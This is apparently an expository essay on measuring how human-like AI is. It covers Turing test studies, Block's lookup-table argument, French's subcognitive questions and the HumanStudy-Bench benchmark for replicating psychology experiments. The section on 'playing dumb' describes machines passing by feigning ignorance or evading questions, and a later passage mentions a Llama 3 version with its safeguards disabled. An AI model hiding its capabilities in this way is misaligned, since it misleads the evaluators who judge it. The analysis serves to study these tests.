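For the 2024 study, GPT-4 read 500 transcripts of earlier two-party games, half of them with human witnesses, and was right 36 per cent of the time. It judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 71 per cent of cases but real people in only 35 per cent. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o was right 49 per cent of the time and called 81 per cent of all witnesses human. Almost two-thirds of the witnesses were machines, so usually answering "human" lowered its score. GPT-4o recognised 92 per cent of the people and 25 per cent of the machines, so it would have scored about 58 per cent if the two groups had been the same size.

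By Watt's standard, GPT-4o judged rather differently from people. Rathi and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.20 between GPT-4o and the original interrogators, 0.43 between those interrogators and people who read the transcripts, and 0.54 among the readers. Since people agreed only moderately with one another, there may be no single human pattern of judgement for a machine to match.

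### One bit per game

A game ends with one of two verdicts, so it yields at most one bit of information. A machine that uses dated slang and one that knows too much chemistry may both win 45 per cent of their games, and their developers can't tell from that score what to fix. In a three-party game, the verdict also depends on the other witness, so a machine can lose because its opponent was unusually funny or win because its opponent was bored.

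Researchers can recover some of the missing detail from transcripts, confidence ratings and the reasons interrogators give. In Jones and Bergen's data, verdicts were especially accurate when interrogators cited how a witness handled questions, such as always asking one back. They were also accurate when interrogators judged a witness human because it didn't know something that any AI should know. These findings point to two specific faults in the machines, which habitually return questions and show knowledge that most people lack.

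However, interrogators' reasons are a weak basis for diagnosis. Interrogators wrote them after deciding, and some could cite only a feeling. In the 2025 study, people who read a transcript disagreed with the original interrogator 32 per cent of the time, so a verdict partly depends on who gives it. Even a perfect account of why an interrogator chose one witness would cover only what came up in the conversation. If nobody asked the machine to choose between a sure gain and a gamble, the transcript would contain no evidence of how it chooses.

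### Playing dumb

A machine can also pass by concealing what it can do. In *The Questioning Turing Test*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Edinburgh, Damassino (2019) calls this artificial stupidity, a set of strategies for exploiting the judge's beliefs through conversation that is evasive and uncooperative but still human-like. His earliest example is ELIZA. He distinguishes this evasion from artificial fallibility, in which a machine makes genuine mistakes. For example, if a witness changes the subject whenever numbers come up, the judge can't assess its arithmetic as they could if it had attempted a sum and got it wrong.

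Current models can imitate some human limitations when instructed to. Jones and Bergen prompted models to give short replies as a character without expansive knowledge of the world. In the UC San Diego announcement, Bergen explains that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, not by showing off knowledge.

A machine can pass by pretending ignorance or evading questions, which is a stronger objection to the test as a measure of intelligence than as a measure of human-likeness. Most people don't know the capital of Burkina Faso, so a machine that says it doesn't know is behaving as most people would. But pretended ignorance makes it harder to predict the machine's behaviour elsewhere from the verdict, because the pretence may vanish when the prompt changes, while a person's ignorance stays. Evasion makes prediction even harder, because a witness that answers "idk" to every hard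 question can pass without showing how it would have answered any of them.

In Damassino's Questioning Turing Test, the hidden player has to complete an enquiry by questioning the judge, who answers and then decides whether the player is human. The score also depends on whether the player completes the enquiry and how few questions it needs. Evasion no longer works, because a player that avoids the task won't complete the enquiry. But the added scores measure competence, so a machine that needed fewer questions than any person would score very well on them while behaving unlike people. Damassino compares machines' scores with those of human players, which would at least reveal such a difference.

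### Block's stored conversations

A machine can also pass by using stored replies, as in the table that Block imagined. Block was attacking the view that a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. He thought human judges might reject an intelligent machine for its "machinish" style or accept a mindless one that was cleverly built. To set this problem aside, he supposed that someone could define a sensible reply without using judges.

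The table is his counterexample. There are only finitely many conversations that two parties could type in an hour. Imagine that a huge team of programmers lists every one in which at least one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. In a test, the machine does the following:

1. The interrogator types sentence A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
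3. The interrogator types sentence C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on.

The machine always replies sensibly, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man seems brilliant until an observer learns his method. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

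One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block's deliberately rough estimate is that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his counterexample needs only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. Another objection is that the table works only for tests of limited length. He answers that people couldn't pass an endless test either, because they die.

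McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the table would be mindless. If cognitive science produced a working computer model of a human mind, another program could automatically convert it into a table by calculating its reply to every possible conversation, without a programmer having thought of any of the replies. McDermott argues that anyone who grants the model mental states should also grant them to the table, since the table is only an optimised version of the same program. A later reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but holds that its linguistic behaviour shows this, rather than its inner workings.

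McDermott's objection weakens Block's example but doesn't settle what passing the test shows about intelligence. The dispute continues over language models. In *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport distinguishes three views: that language models have passed and show signs of thought, that they have passed without being intelligent, and that they have not passed.

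Block's argument has less force against human-likeness, which concerns behaviour and not its cause. A table that always gave Aunt Bertha's replies would match her perfectly in conversation for the hour it covered. But that match would give no basis for predicting anything else, because the table would have no replies for after the hour and could not do other things she does, such as shopping. Language models differ from such a table because they compose replies to sentences that nobody has typed before. Even so, a convincing conversation supports predictions about other behaviour only if whatever produced the conversation also governs that behaviour.

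### What the test does well

Jones and Bergen defend the Turing test partly because it is interactive and adversarial. A model can do well on a fixed list of questions by memorising the answers or finding a shortcut, whereas an interrogator can raise any subject and follow up on weak replies.

A displaced Turing test can show how much interaction helps judges. New judges read the transcript of a finished game and give a verdict without asking any questions. In the 2024 study by Rathi and colleagues, readers were right 49 per cent of the time and the original interrogators 65 per cent. However, the readers were psychology students, while the interrogators had come from social media. For the 2025 study, the researchers drew both groups from the same population. The 111 students in the live games were right 64 per cent of the time as interrogators, and 50 readers were right 60 per cent of the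 time, which is not a significant difference. Readers judged the most convincing GPT-4o witness to be human 84 per cent of the time, more often than they judged real people to be human.

These results suggest that interrogators gain little from choosing their own questions, at least with the questions they usually choose. They don't show that questioning is useless, because the readers could see the answers to someone else's questions. In Kreiman's study, judges mostly read conversations in which nobody was trying to detect a machine, and their accuracy averaged 57 per cent. When the group ran a live three-party version, in which judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5, every verdict was correct. Part of this success came from easy clues, such as refusals in which the model identified itself as an AI, and differences in the length and timing of replies. The group then replaced GPT-3.5 with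 a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards disabled. Judges began to make mistakes, but they detected the machine more often as the number of exchanges grew.

The three-party format also makes the test harder to pass. Jones and Bergen point out that to win half its games, a machine has to seem more human than its opponent in those games, rather than just plausible on its own. They argue that superficial faults can make a machine lose but that superficial tricks cannot make it win. This is too strong if interrogators judge mainly by style, since style could then decide the comparison. But tricks alone have not been enough so far. ELIZA usually lost, and so did Rahimov and colleagues' very small language model in the stricter games, even with a persona prompt.

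In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, the cognitive scientist Harnad (1991) defends the test by arguing that nobody can observe another mind directly, so in practice we all use some form of Turing test on one another. This is a reason to take behaviour seriously as evidence, though a few minutes of typed chat are a much smaller sample of behaviour than we usually have from people we know.

The test directly measures whether a machine can pass as human. Jones and Bergen call this ability substitutability, meaning that the machine can take a person's place in a conversation without the other party noticing. For someone worried about fraud, it doesn't matter that judges rely on slang or have mistaken ideas about chatbots, because a fraudster's victims do the same. But the judges and the conversation must resemble the real case. A five-minute chat between paid strangers is good evidence about brief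 contact with strangers online, but much weaker evidence about a deception that lasts for months.

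## Why known experimental effects can serve as a test

In a conversational Turing test, the judge chooses the questions and decides which answers sound human, and can go wrong on both counts. In a replication test, researchers settle both matters beforehand. The questions come from a published experiment, and people's recorded answers set the standard. The argument for replacing the judge in this way has three premises:

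1. Under specified conditions, people reliably show certain effects, such as gambling more when they read about deaths instead of lives saved.
2. Each effect yields a prediction about how responses will differ between conditions, and a machine's responses can fail to match it.
3. Many such predictions, taken together, describe human behaviour in parts.

Researchers call each prediction a behavioural hypothesis. If the premises hold, a machine whose responses match a set of these hypotheses behaves like people on the tested effects. If its responses don't match one of them, the machine differs from people in a known respect.

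Almost any program that can read will prefer ten dollars to five, so that preference is poor evidence of human-likeness. The framing effect is better evidence because a program that answers at random won't show it, and neither will a perfectly consistent reasoner.

Matching people on known effects shows that a machine responds as they do only on those effects. A machine that matches people on framing may still differ from them in how much it trusts strangers, and no number of successes rules out a failure on the next effect. Success on many varied effects gives some reason to expect success on similar ones, but only further tests can show how much. A match also doesn't show that the machine produces its responses the way people do. Block's table of stored replies would make the same gambles as Aunt Bertha, without weighing gains against losses, if its programmers had copied her choices.

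### French's questionnaire

The idea of measuring human answers in advance is older than language models. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) let the interrogator poll people from the same culture as the players before the imitation game. During the game she asks both witnesses the same questions and picks the one whose answers are closer to the poll's average as the human, so she doesn't have to rely on her own idea of how people talk.

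French, a psychologist, wanted the interrogator to ask "subcognitive" questions, whose answers depend on unconscious associations between ideas. One of his tests uses the lexical decision task, in which people see a string of letters and decide as fast as they can whether it is a word. They recognise "butter" sooner after seeing "bread" than after seeing "dog", an effect called associative priming. The interrogator would record people's average recognition times the day before and give both witnesses the same task.

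French's other tests are rating games, in which people score things from 0 to 10. One game asks how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or of air-filled bags worn on the feet for walking on water. It also asks how plausible "Flugly" is as a child's name for a teddy bear, or as the surname of a glamorous film star. French thought "Flugblogs" a terrible name for a cereal because it brings to mind "ugh", "thug" and "blob". "Flugly" works for a teddy bear because it suggests "snugly" and "cuddly", and even "ugly" recalls the Ugly Duckling. Another game uses ordinary words and asks people to rate dry leaves as hiding places or radios as musical instruments. He guessed that people might give the leaves a 4 and the radios a 3 or 4.

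French expected any machine that had not lived a human life to fail. A machine could not look up the invented word "Flugly", and programmers could not write down the strength of every association between human concepts. For example, people link the steps of baking a cake in the order they perform them. Associations also depend on the body. French imagined a being just like us except that its eyes are on its knees. Its associations with long trousers and crowded hallways would be so different from ours that a questioner could detect the difference by teletype.

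French took this as an argument against using the Turing test to measure intelligence. He compared it to a test for flight invented on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. An object passes if observers watching a radar screen can't tell it from a seagull, so helicopters and hummingbirds fail. In his view, the Turing test detects only human intelligence. That is a serious fault in a test of intelligence, but a test of human-likeness should be sensitive to the differences between human intelligence and other kinds.

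The scoring rule is a weaker part of the proposal. Suppose individual people typically differ from the average rating by two points on each question. A machine that had learned the averages could give them every time and come closer to the poll than almost any real person. The interrogator would then pick the machine as the human because its answers were more typical than a person's. To avoid this mistake, the interrogator would have to compare the spread of answers as well as the average, which takes a sample of machine responses instead of a single witness.

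### Answers learned from text

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a machine without a body could find suitable answers in text. His program, PMI-IR, used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to count how often words appeared near each other. To rate "Flugly", it looked for words beginning with "Flu" close to "actress", "accountant" or "bear". Such pairings appeared on 1 of 12,216 pages about glamorous actresses, 4 of 21,682 pages that mentioned accountants and movies, and 421 of 508,833 pages about teddy bears. Converted to a ten-point scale, these proportions gave ratings of 1, 2 and 10, ranking the three uses as French had expected.

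The success was fragile. In *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, French and Labiouse (2001) pointed out that "Fluviana", a plausible name for a film star, would have received the same ratings as "Flugly". They also had 26 undergraduates rate how well various nouns described lawyers. The students' top choices included "slimeballs" and "sharks", but PMI-IR rated lawyers slightly higher as kangaroos than as slimeballs. Its ratings of first names for a father and for a mother had a correlation of 0.99, and "John" ranked first in both. Pages that mention fathers usually mention mothers too, and the program had no other information about either.

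French and Labiouse added that an interrogator would still detect a better program, because she could try her questions on it beforehand and keep only those it failed. Questions chosen this way are useful for detecting a machine, but they are a poor measure of how similar it is to people. If a machine matched people on 990 questions out of 1,000, the interrogator would ask only the other ten. To measure similarity fairly, a tester has to choose the questions without looking at the machine's answers.

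French later softened his prediction. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012), he suggested that a machine with recordings of everything that millions of people had seen, heard and read might build associations like theirs and cope even with "Flugblogs". He also described an experiment in which people put their palms together, fold their middle fingers down so that the knuckles touch, and try to part each pair of fingertips in turn. The ring fingers will not separate. A machine without fingers cannot try this, but French noted that it could find the answer online once somebody had posted it. Later that year, in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, he still expected thousands of other questions about bodies and mental quirks to expose any machine.

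Language models have since won conversational Turing tests, but those wins are little evidence for or against French's prediction, because the interrogators mostly made small talk and had no measured human answers to compare the replies with. Studies of word meaning are more relevant. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared GPT-4's ratings of words with people's. The median correlation was 0.77 for emotion and other non-bodily dimensions, and 0.57 for sensory and motor ones. This agreement is much higher than French's argument would suggest, though it is lowest for the sensory and motor dimensions, as he would have expected.

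Models can also link the sounds of made-up words to meanings. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to invent a vocabulary for a fictional tribe, using words that sound like what they mean. For "movement" it proposed "Looana". The researchers then gave 672 Czech and German speakers two invented words at a time and asked them to match the words to two meanings. They did better than Czech speakers had done with real words from Turkish and Japanese (57 and 60 per cent correct, where guessing would give 50). Simulated participants based on GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better still. The models had evidently learned associations between sound and meaning from text, but they differed from people in making the matches more accurately.

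*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) suggests that French was wrong about ratings but partly right about spontaneous associations. The researchers tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on both kinds of task. When models rated nouns on given dimensions such as colour or emotion, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, while the ratings of two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.87 with each other. The researchers also asked for whatever properties came to mind for abstract words such as "justice", and sorted the answers into categories such as emotion and sensory experience. No model did better than 0.38 on this task, compared with about 0.97 for people. The models gave too many verbal associations and too few properties connected with feelings. Larger models were better at rating but not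 reliably better at free association.

The evidence on priming is mixed as well. According to *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), an earlier study used models' word associations to predict how quickly people respond in the lexical decision task, but found that people's associations were considerably more diverse than the models'. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) looks at a simpler effect, in which people classify a word faster if they have seen it before. The average response time of 40 people fell from 648 milliseconds at the first exposure to 539 at the fourth, and the benefit faded as the gap between exposures grew. Models further trained to follow instructions showed this fading, but models trained only to predict text did not. In some of the instruction-trained models, however, repetition interfered with the response, which never happened in people.

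A machine can learn many human associations without living a human life, because people have written so much about their lives. The remaining differences may come from the lack of a body, but Chlapanis and colleagues found that training matters too. Models not yet trained to follow instructions were moderately closer to people on free association.

### Turing Experiments

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) introduced the Turing Experiment, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of an experiment on a whole sample of people. Unlike French's test, it doesn't involve a single machine posing as a human or an interrogator trying to identify it. The inputs are the experimental conditions and details of the participants, such as their names. The output is a written record of what each simulated participant did, which researchers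 can compare with the human results.

The method turns an experiment into a story for the model to finish:

1. A program inserts a name and a condition into a fixed text. In one experiment, the text reports that Ms. Olson had to judge whether a sentence was grammatical, and it breaks off just before her answer.
2. The model supplies the missing words.
3. The program saves the completed text as one participant's record, changes the name and starts again.

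Aher and colleagues combined the titles Mr. and Ms. with 500 American surnames, 100 from each of five racial groups, to make 1,000 participants. When only a few answers were valid, they did not need to draw them at random. They calculated the expected share of each answer from the model's own probabilities:

share of answer *i* = p(*i*) / Z, where Z = p(1) + p(2) + … + p(*k*)

Here p(*i*) is the probability that the model continues the text with answer *i*, and *k* is the number of valid answers. If the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.57 and "reject" 0.38, then Z is 0.95, and the other 5 per cent of continuations would be neither answer. The share of acceptances is 0.57/0.95, or 60 per cent. The researchers reworded each prompt until Z was close to 1, and only then looked at the experimental result. This kept them from choosing whichever wording produced the human effect.

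The first two experiments used five OpenAI models, of which text-davinci-002 was the most expensive and supposedly the most capable. All five are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept a single dollar, but people usually reject very unfair offers. Players simulated with text-davinci-002 nearly always accepted $5 or more and rarely accepted $1 or nothing, much as people do. The smaller models barely responded to the size of the offer. Two accepted almost every offer and another rejected almost every offer.

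The names affected the results too. With text-davinci-002, men accepted $2 from a woman about 60 per cent of the time, while women accepted $2 from a man 20 per cent of the time. Studies of people have found gender differences in this game, but the findings conflict, so it is hard to say whether the model was reproducing human behaviour or a stereotype.

The second experiment used garden path sentences, which are grammatical but lead the reader into a wrong interpretation. A shortened example is "While the student read the notes blew off the desk." A comma after "read" removes the difficulty. Simulated participants judged 24 such sentences and the same 24 with the comma. With text-davinci-002, they called every garden path sentence ungrammatical more often than the version with the comma. Two of the smaller models showed the same pattern more weakly. The comparison with people is only approximate,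 because the human study measured how often readers misunderstood the sentences, not whether they thought them grammatical.

The third was Stanley Milgram's 1963 study of obedience, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks are fake, and the victim is an actor who starts pounding on the wall at 300 volts. The simulation built a long story over 30 shock levels. At each level, text-davinci-002 wrote what the participant did next, and further prompts had the same model classify whether the participant had obeyed and whether they had quit. If the participant disobeyed, the program added one of the experimenter's standard replies, such as an order to continue.

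Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 (65 per cent). Samples of this size could easily differ by ten points by chance. The timing also matched, since 23 of the 25 simulated participants who stopped early did so after the pounding began. But the model both wrote the behaviour and classified it, so any error in its classifications would have changed the count.

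A Turing Experiment should not use a model trained on the experiment's data, and Aher and colleagues acknowledged that their model's training data almost certainly included descriptions of these famous studies. They therefore wrote new garden path sentences and a new obedience story, in which the participant plunges a sleepy driver into water. The garden path effect reappeared, and 75 of 100 simulated participants again obeyed to the end. The researchers acknowledge that the new story is still close to Milgram's, so it reduces but does not eliminate the concern that the model was recalling the original study.

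### The hyper-accuracy distortion

The newer models did worse in the fourth experiment, reversing the pattern in the others. It concerned the wisdom of crowds, the finding that the middle value of many people's guesses is often more accurate than most individual guesses. In 1907, Francis Galton reported 787 estimates of the weight of an ox. Their median was within 1 per cent of the true weight, although the middle half of the estimates spanned 74 pounds.

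Aher and colleagues asked 1,500 simulated participants ten factual questions, five from a human study and five new. They told the participants in the prompt that they could not look anything up and should guess if unsure. The table gives the median answer to four of the questions, with the width of the middle half of the answers in brackets. The original davinci was not trained to follow instructions, unlike the three models to its right.

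| Question | People | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bones in an adult human | 190 (108) | 136 (346) | 206 (180) | 206 (0) | 206 (0) | 206 |
| Melting point of aluminium, °C | 240 (532) | 435 (887) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) | 660 (0) | 660 |
| Earth days in a year on Mars | 365 (376) | 327 (658) | 366 (322) | 687 (0) | 687 (0) | 687 |
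| Speed of sound in air, metres per second | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 340 (2) | 343 (0) | 340 (0) | 343 |

With text-davinci-003, most simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions. The researchers call this the hyper-accuracy distortion. They use "distortion" for a systematic difference between simulated and real behaviour, whereas a bias may be common to both. The Mars question shows that a model can become less human as it becomes more accurate. People's median answer was the length of a year on Earth, and text-davinci-002 came within a day of it, but the newer models no longer made this mistake. Their answers also lacked the variation found between people, so there was no range of guesses to pool.

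Training models to be truthful and helpful probably caused the distortion. It grew with successive versions that presumably had more of this training, but OpenAI had not published enough detail to confirm the explanation. The prompts may also have contributed, since they gave each participant little more than a name. In conversational tests, by contrast, persona prompts often tell the model to play someone with limited knowledge.

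The distortion matters wherever a model has to represent what people don't know. A science tutor that assumes every pupil knows the melting point of aluminium will teach badly. The experiment revealed the problem and the kind of question that produces it, while an interrogator making small talk would probably never discover the problem.

### Asking how the program reasons

Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2023), in *What Should Replace the Turing Test?*, also wanted to treat the machine as a participant in psychological experiments, but they asked a more ambitious question, whether a program reasons in the way people do. They believed that chatbots already passed the Turing test without thinking. Their replacement has three steps:

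1. Give the program inferences on which people depart from standard logic. If its answers differ from people's, it does not reason as they do, and the test ends.
2. Ask the program to explain its own answers.
3. If possible, examine its source code for the main components of programs known to simulate human reasoning.

In one of their examples, people readily conclude from "It is cold or cloudy" that it is possibly cold. This inference is invalid in standard logics of possibility, because the statement would also be true if it were cloudy and could not be cold. People also reject some valid inferences. If Ann is intelligent, it follows logically that she is intelligent or rich, or both, but people reject this conclusion. A program that also rejects it would next have to explain why. A human-like explanation is that nothing in the premise supports the possibility that Ann is rich.

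Johnson-Laird and Ragni look at the program's code because different procedures can produce the same answers. Matching answers are therefore enough to show that a program agrees with people on an effect, but not that it reasons as they do. They compare inspecting the code, their final step, to a brain-imaging study. In it, they want to find separate systems for quick intuition and slower deliberation, and a way of adjusting the meaning of words such as "or" to their context.

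The later steps are harder to apply than the first. A language model may have learned what a human explanation sounds like, so its explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. The code test also depends on a theory of human reasoning that Johnson-Laird himself developed, in a field where the authors admit that the mechanisms are controversial. They call the result equivocal for programs based on deep learning, which include language models, until some other algorithm can explain how the program reasons. Their proposal can therefore rule out human-like reasoning in a language model but cannot yet confirm it.

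### The single hypothesis as the unit of testing

Liu and colleagues return to testing behaviour alone. They credit Turing Experiments with establishing the approach, but they evaluate each behavioural hypothesis separately and use only hypotheses that later research on people has supported. For each one, they check whether simulated participants show the same effect under corresponding conditions. The simulated participants may reproduce the effect, miss it, reverse it or get its size wrong. Their platform, HumanStudy-Bench, scores 45 hypotheses from 12 studies. Liu and colleagues argue that this method is more objective, detailed and repeatable than a judge's verdict.

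Requiring later support strengthens the premise that people show the effects reliably. Liu and colleagues accept either direct support from a study of the same or a closely matched comparison, or related support, which establishes only the broader effect. One hypothesis is that people offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse. The original 1994 experiment found a very large difference, with a *d* of about 1.6, while two later sources reported about 0.4. The direction of the effect is much better established than its size, and a machine might match people on only one of them.

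Testing each hypothesis separately also reveals partial matches that a single verdict on the whole experiment could hide. For example, a model's choices in the disease problem might shift with the wording but not reverse.

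## Choosing the effects and rebuilding the experiments

To build HumanStudy-Bench, Liu and colleagues started from about 100 published studies, kept 12, and rebuilt each one as an experiment that a program can run on a language model. The scoring is automatic, but people decided which effects to include, what counts as the human result, and what a simulated participant reads. These decisions can change a machine's score, much as the time limit or the choice of interrogator can in a conversational Turing test.

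### Twelve studies out of a hundred

A study qualified only if its article documented the materials, instructions and conditions, reported outcomes as numbers, and specified the statistical tests. The experiment also had to work without special equipment such as a brain scanner. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier account of the project, also ruled out long training programmes. The 12 remaining studies include four each on individual thinking, games between players and social psychology. The last two columns of the table count the scored hypotheses by the kind of later evidence behind them.

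| Original study | What a participant does | Direct support | Related support |
|---|---|---|---|
| False consensus (1977) | Makes a choice in a short dilemma and estimates how many peers would do the same | 1 | 4 |
| Anchoring (1995) | Says whether a quantity is above or below a given number, then estimates it | 2 | 2 |
| Framing (1981) | Chooses between options in the disease problem and similar puzzles | 2 | 2 |
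| Representativeness (1972) | Judges how likely samples are, such as orders of boys and girls in a family | 6 | 0 |
| Beauty contest (1995) | Guesses a number from 0 to 100, aiming for a set multiple of the average guess | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (1992) | Decides whether to cooperate with an opponent, and whether to pay to learn the opponent's move | 0 | 1 |
| Bargaining (1994) | Offers a partner a share of $5 or $10 | 0 | 2 |
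| Trust game (1995) | Sends part of $10 to a partner, who receives triple the amount and may return some | 2 | 2 |
| Intentional action (2003) | Judges whether a company chairman caused a side effect on purpose | 2 | 2 |
| Impression formation (1946) | Reads a list of someone's traits and describes the person | 2 | 3 |
| Minimal groups (1996) | Joins a group by coin toss and divides points between members of both groups | 0 | 1 |
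| Pluralistic ignorance (1993) | Rates their own comfort with campus drinking and that of other students | 1 | 2 |

### Direct and related support

Of the 45 scored hypotheses, 21 have direct support from a later experiment or meta-analysis (a study that pools results from many experiments) that closely matched the original comparison. These include all six representativeness hypotheses, because researchers repeated nine of the 1972 experiments in 2024.

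The other 24 have only indirect support, from evidence for the broader effect. For example, the prisoner's dilemma study has one scored hypothesis, and the two later experiments cited for it examined people's willingness to pay for information that cannot help them decide. They support the general tendency but did not test it in the 1992 game.

A machine may fail to confirm a hypothesis of this kind because it differs from people or because the specific effect is weaker among people than the original study suggested. A failure on one of the 21 directly supported hypotheses is therefore better evidence that the machine differs from people.

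Liu and colleagues also tested some hypotheses that they did not score, either because later studies had given mixed or contrary results or because they found no later studies. If half of the later human samples showed an effect and half did not, a machine would resemble some samples and differ from others whether or not it showed the effect, so we would learn little from its result about its human-likeness. The unscored hypotheses apparently include the better-known finding from the prisoner's dilemma study, that people cooperate more when they don't know the opponent's move.

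### Psychology's replication record

Many published effects do not replicate. In the early 2010s the psychologist Brian Nosek and his colleagues repeated the work in 100 psychology papers and matched the original results only 39 per cent of the time (The New York Times, 2026). Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, later tested 164 papers from 2009 to 2018. They found a significant result in the original direction for 49 per cent of the papers, and for the same share of the 58 psychology papers. Few of the replications were too small to detect an effect of the original size, and the median replication had a 99.6 per cent chance of doing so.

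If a benchmark took its 45 hypotheses at random from such papers, and the success rate was 49 per cent, a machine that behaved exactly like people would confirm only about 22 of them and would appear to fail on the rest. A machine that repeated the papers' conclusions from memory would score higher than real people.

The original studies in HumanStudy-Bench date from 1946 to 2003 and include some of the best-known experiments in psychology, so the 49 per cent figure doesn't apply to them directly, but it is a reason to check each effect before using it as a standard. The earlier version of the benchmark listed three supporting studies for one main hypothesis per paper. The current version checks every scored hypothesis separately, which is stricter because one article can contain both a well-supported effect and a doubtful one.

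Tyner and colleagues warn that a single replication does not show whether the original claim was right or wrong. The success rate also depends on how success is defined, and it ranged from 29 to 75 per cent across the 13 measures they applied. Some of the support in HumanStudy-Bench is weak because it comes from a single source. The six representativeness hypotheses all rest on the 2024 replication, and the six from the beauty contest rest on one paper from 1998.

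### Which human number should a machine match?

Effects that do reappear are often smaller than the originals. In the psychology papers that Tyner and colleagues tested, the median correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.11, or from about 0.6 to 0.2 in Cohen's *d*. Journals mostly publish significant results, and a small study usually reaches significance only if it overestimates the effect, so published estimates tend to be too large even when the effect is real.

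The human standard for framing can vary widely. The original effect size of 1.05 fell to about 0.6 in the large replications, and Liu and colleagues also list later values of 0.31 from a 1998 meta-analysis, 0.97 from a 2001 experiment and 0.52 from a 2018 meta-analysis. A simulated population with an effect of 0.5 would be less than half as responsive to wording as people by the original estimate, almost exactly as responsive by the 2018 meta-analysis, and more responsive by the 1998 one.

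There are reasons for and against each candidate:

- **The original result** comes from the same wording, conditions and statistical test as the simulation, so the comparison is like for like. But it describes one group of students and is probably too large.
- **A meta-analysis** draws on many more people. It also averages over different tasks, however, so a low figure may partly reflect tasks in which wording matters less than it does in the disease problem. It can inherit the inflation too, if journals rejected the studies that found nothing.
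- **A large recent replication** with the original wording avoids most of these problems and describes people closer to the present. For many effects nobody has run one.

Liu and colleagues use later evidence to decide whether to score a hypothesis, but they compare the machine's result with the effect in the original article. They classify a simulated effect as too weak if it is less than half the published one. For the published effect of 1.05, the cutoff is 0.525, so a simulated population that matched the 2018 meta-analysis exactly would fall just below it. They chose a factor of two because large replication projects have found effects averaging about half the original size, but this puts a typical replication right at the cutoff.

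The large recent replication, where one exists, is the best target for testing whether a model behaves like people today. Where there isn't one, it would be safer to report comparisons with both the original result and the best later estimate. The choice matters much less for the direction of an effect, because the later studies of framing all found an effect in the same direction as the first.

### From article to program

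After selecting a study, Liu and colleagues turn its article into instructions for a computer. They extract who took part, what each condition involved, the order of the questions, the statistical tests and the published results. They use language models for much of this work and for other parts of the construction, and people check the output.

| Task | What a language model does | What people do |
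|---|---|---|
| Screening articles | Checks each one against the criteria | Make every decision to include or exclude |
| Finding later evidence | Helps to search the literature | Classify the support for each hypothesis |
| Extracting the experiment | Pulls out the design, hypotheses and statistics | Check every value against the article |
| Writing the software | Drafts the code that runs the study and reads the answers | Review and test the code |
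| Writing life stories for participants | Writes the stories | Look for anything that gives away an answer |

Google's Gemini models did most of this drafting, and a Gemini model was also one of the ten models tested. The human checks reduce the risk that a model's misreading of an experiment ends up in the test.

The original articles report summaries, such as averages and test statistics, but not individual participants' data. In one representativeness task, participants estimate how many families have a particular order of boys and girls, and the correct answer is 72. The software compares the share of simulated participants who answer below 72 with the published share. It cannot check whether the simulated estimates vary as much as people's did, so a simulated population could match the published share with far less varied answers.

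### Running the experiment

For each simulated participant, the software selects a condition, assembles the prompt and stores the answer. It uses as many participants in each condition as the original experiment did. A computer could run a million, but then even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, and researchers could adjust the number until they got the result they wanted. Copying the original sample size prevents such adjustments, but it also makes the simulation as noisy as a small study. One of the 1946 experiments, for example, compared impressions of a "polite" person and a "blunt" one, with 20 people in the first condition and 26 in the second.

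The temperature setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary, is another choice with no human equivalent. In the earlier account, Liu and colleagues ran one model, Gemma 4 26b, at five temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. Its agreement with people showed no consistent trend, so the setting they use, 1.0, was not obviously better or worse than the others, at least for that model.

Everything that happened in the laboratory has to be put into text. The coin toss that assigns people to groups becomes a sentence giving the outcome. In the beauty contest, simulated participants guess in four rounds and read the results after each one. These text versions keep the structure of the task, but some lose part of what the experimenters varied. The bargaining study compared games played for real money with games in which the money was hypothetical. A simulated participant is never paid, so its two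 conditions differ only in the prompt's description of payment. If its offers are the same in both, money may have no effect on them, or the model may be treating both games as hypothetical.

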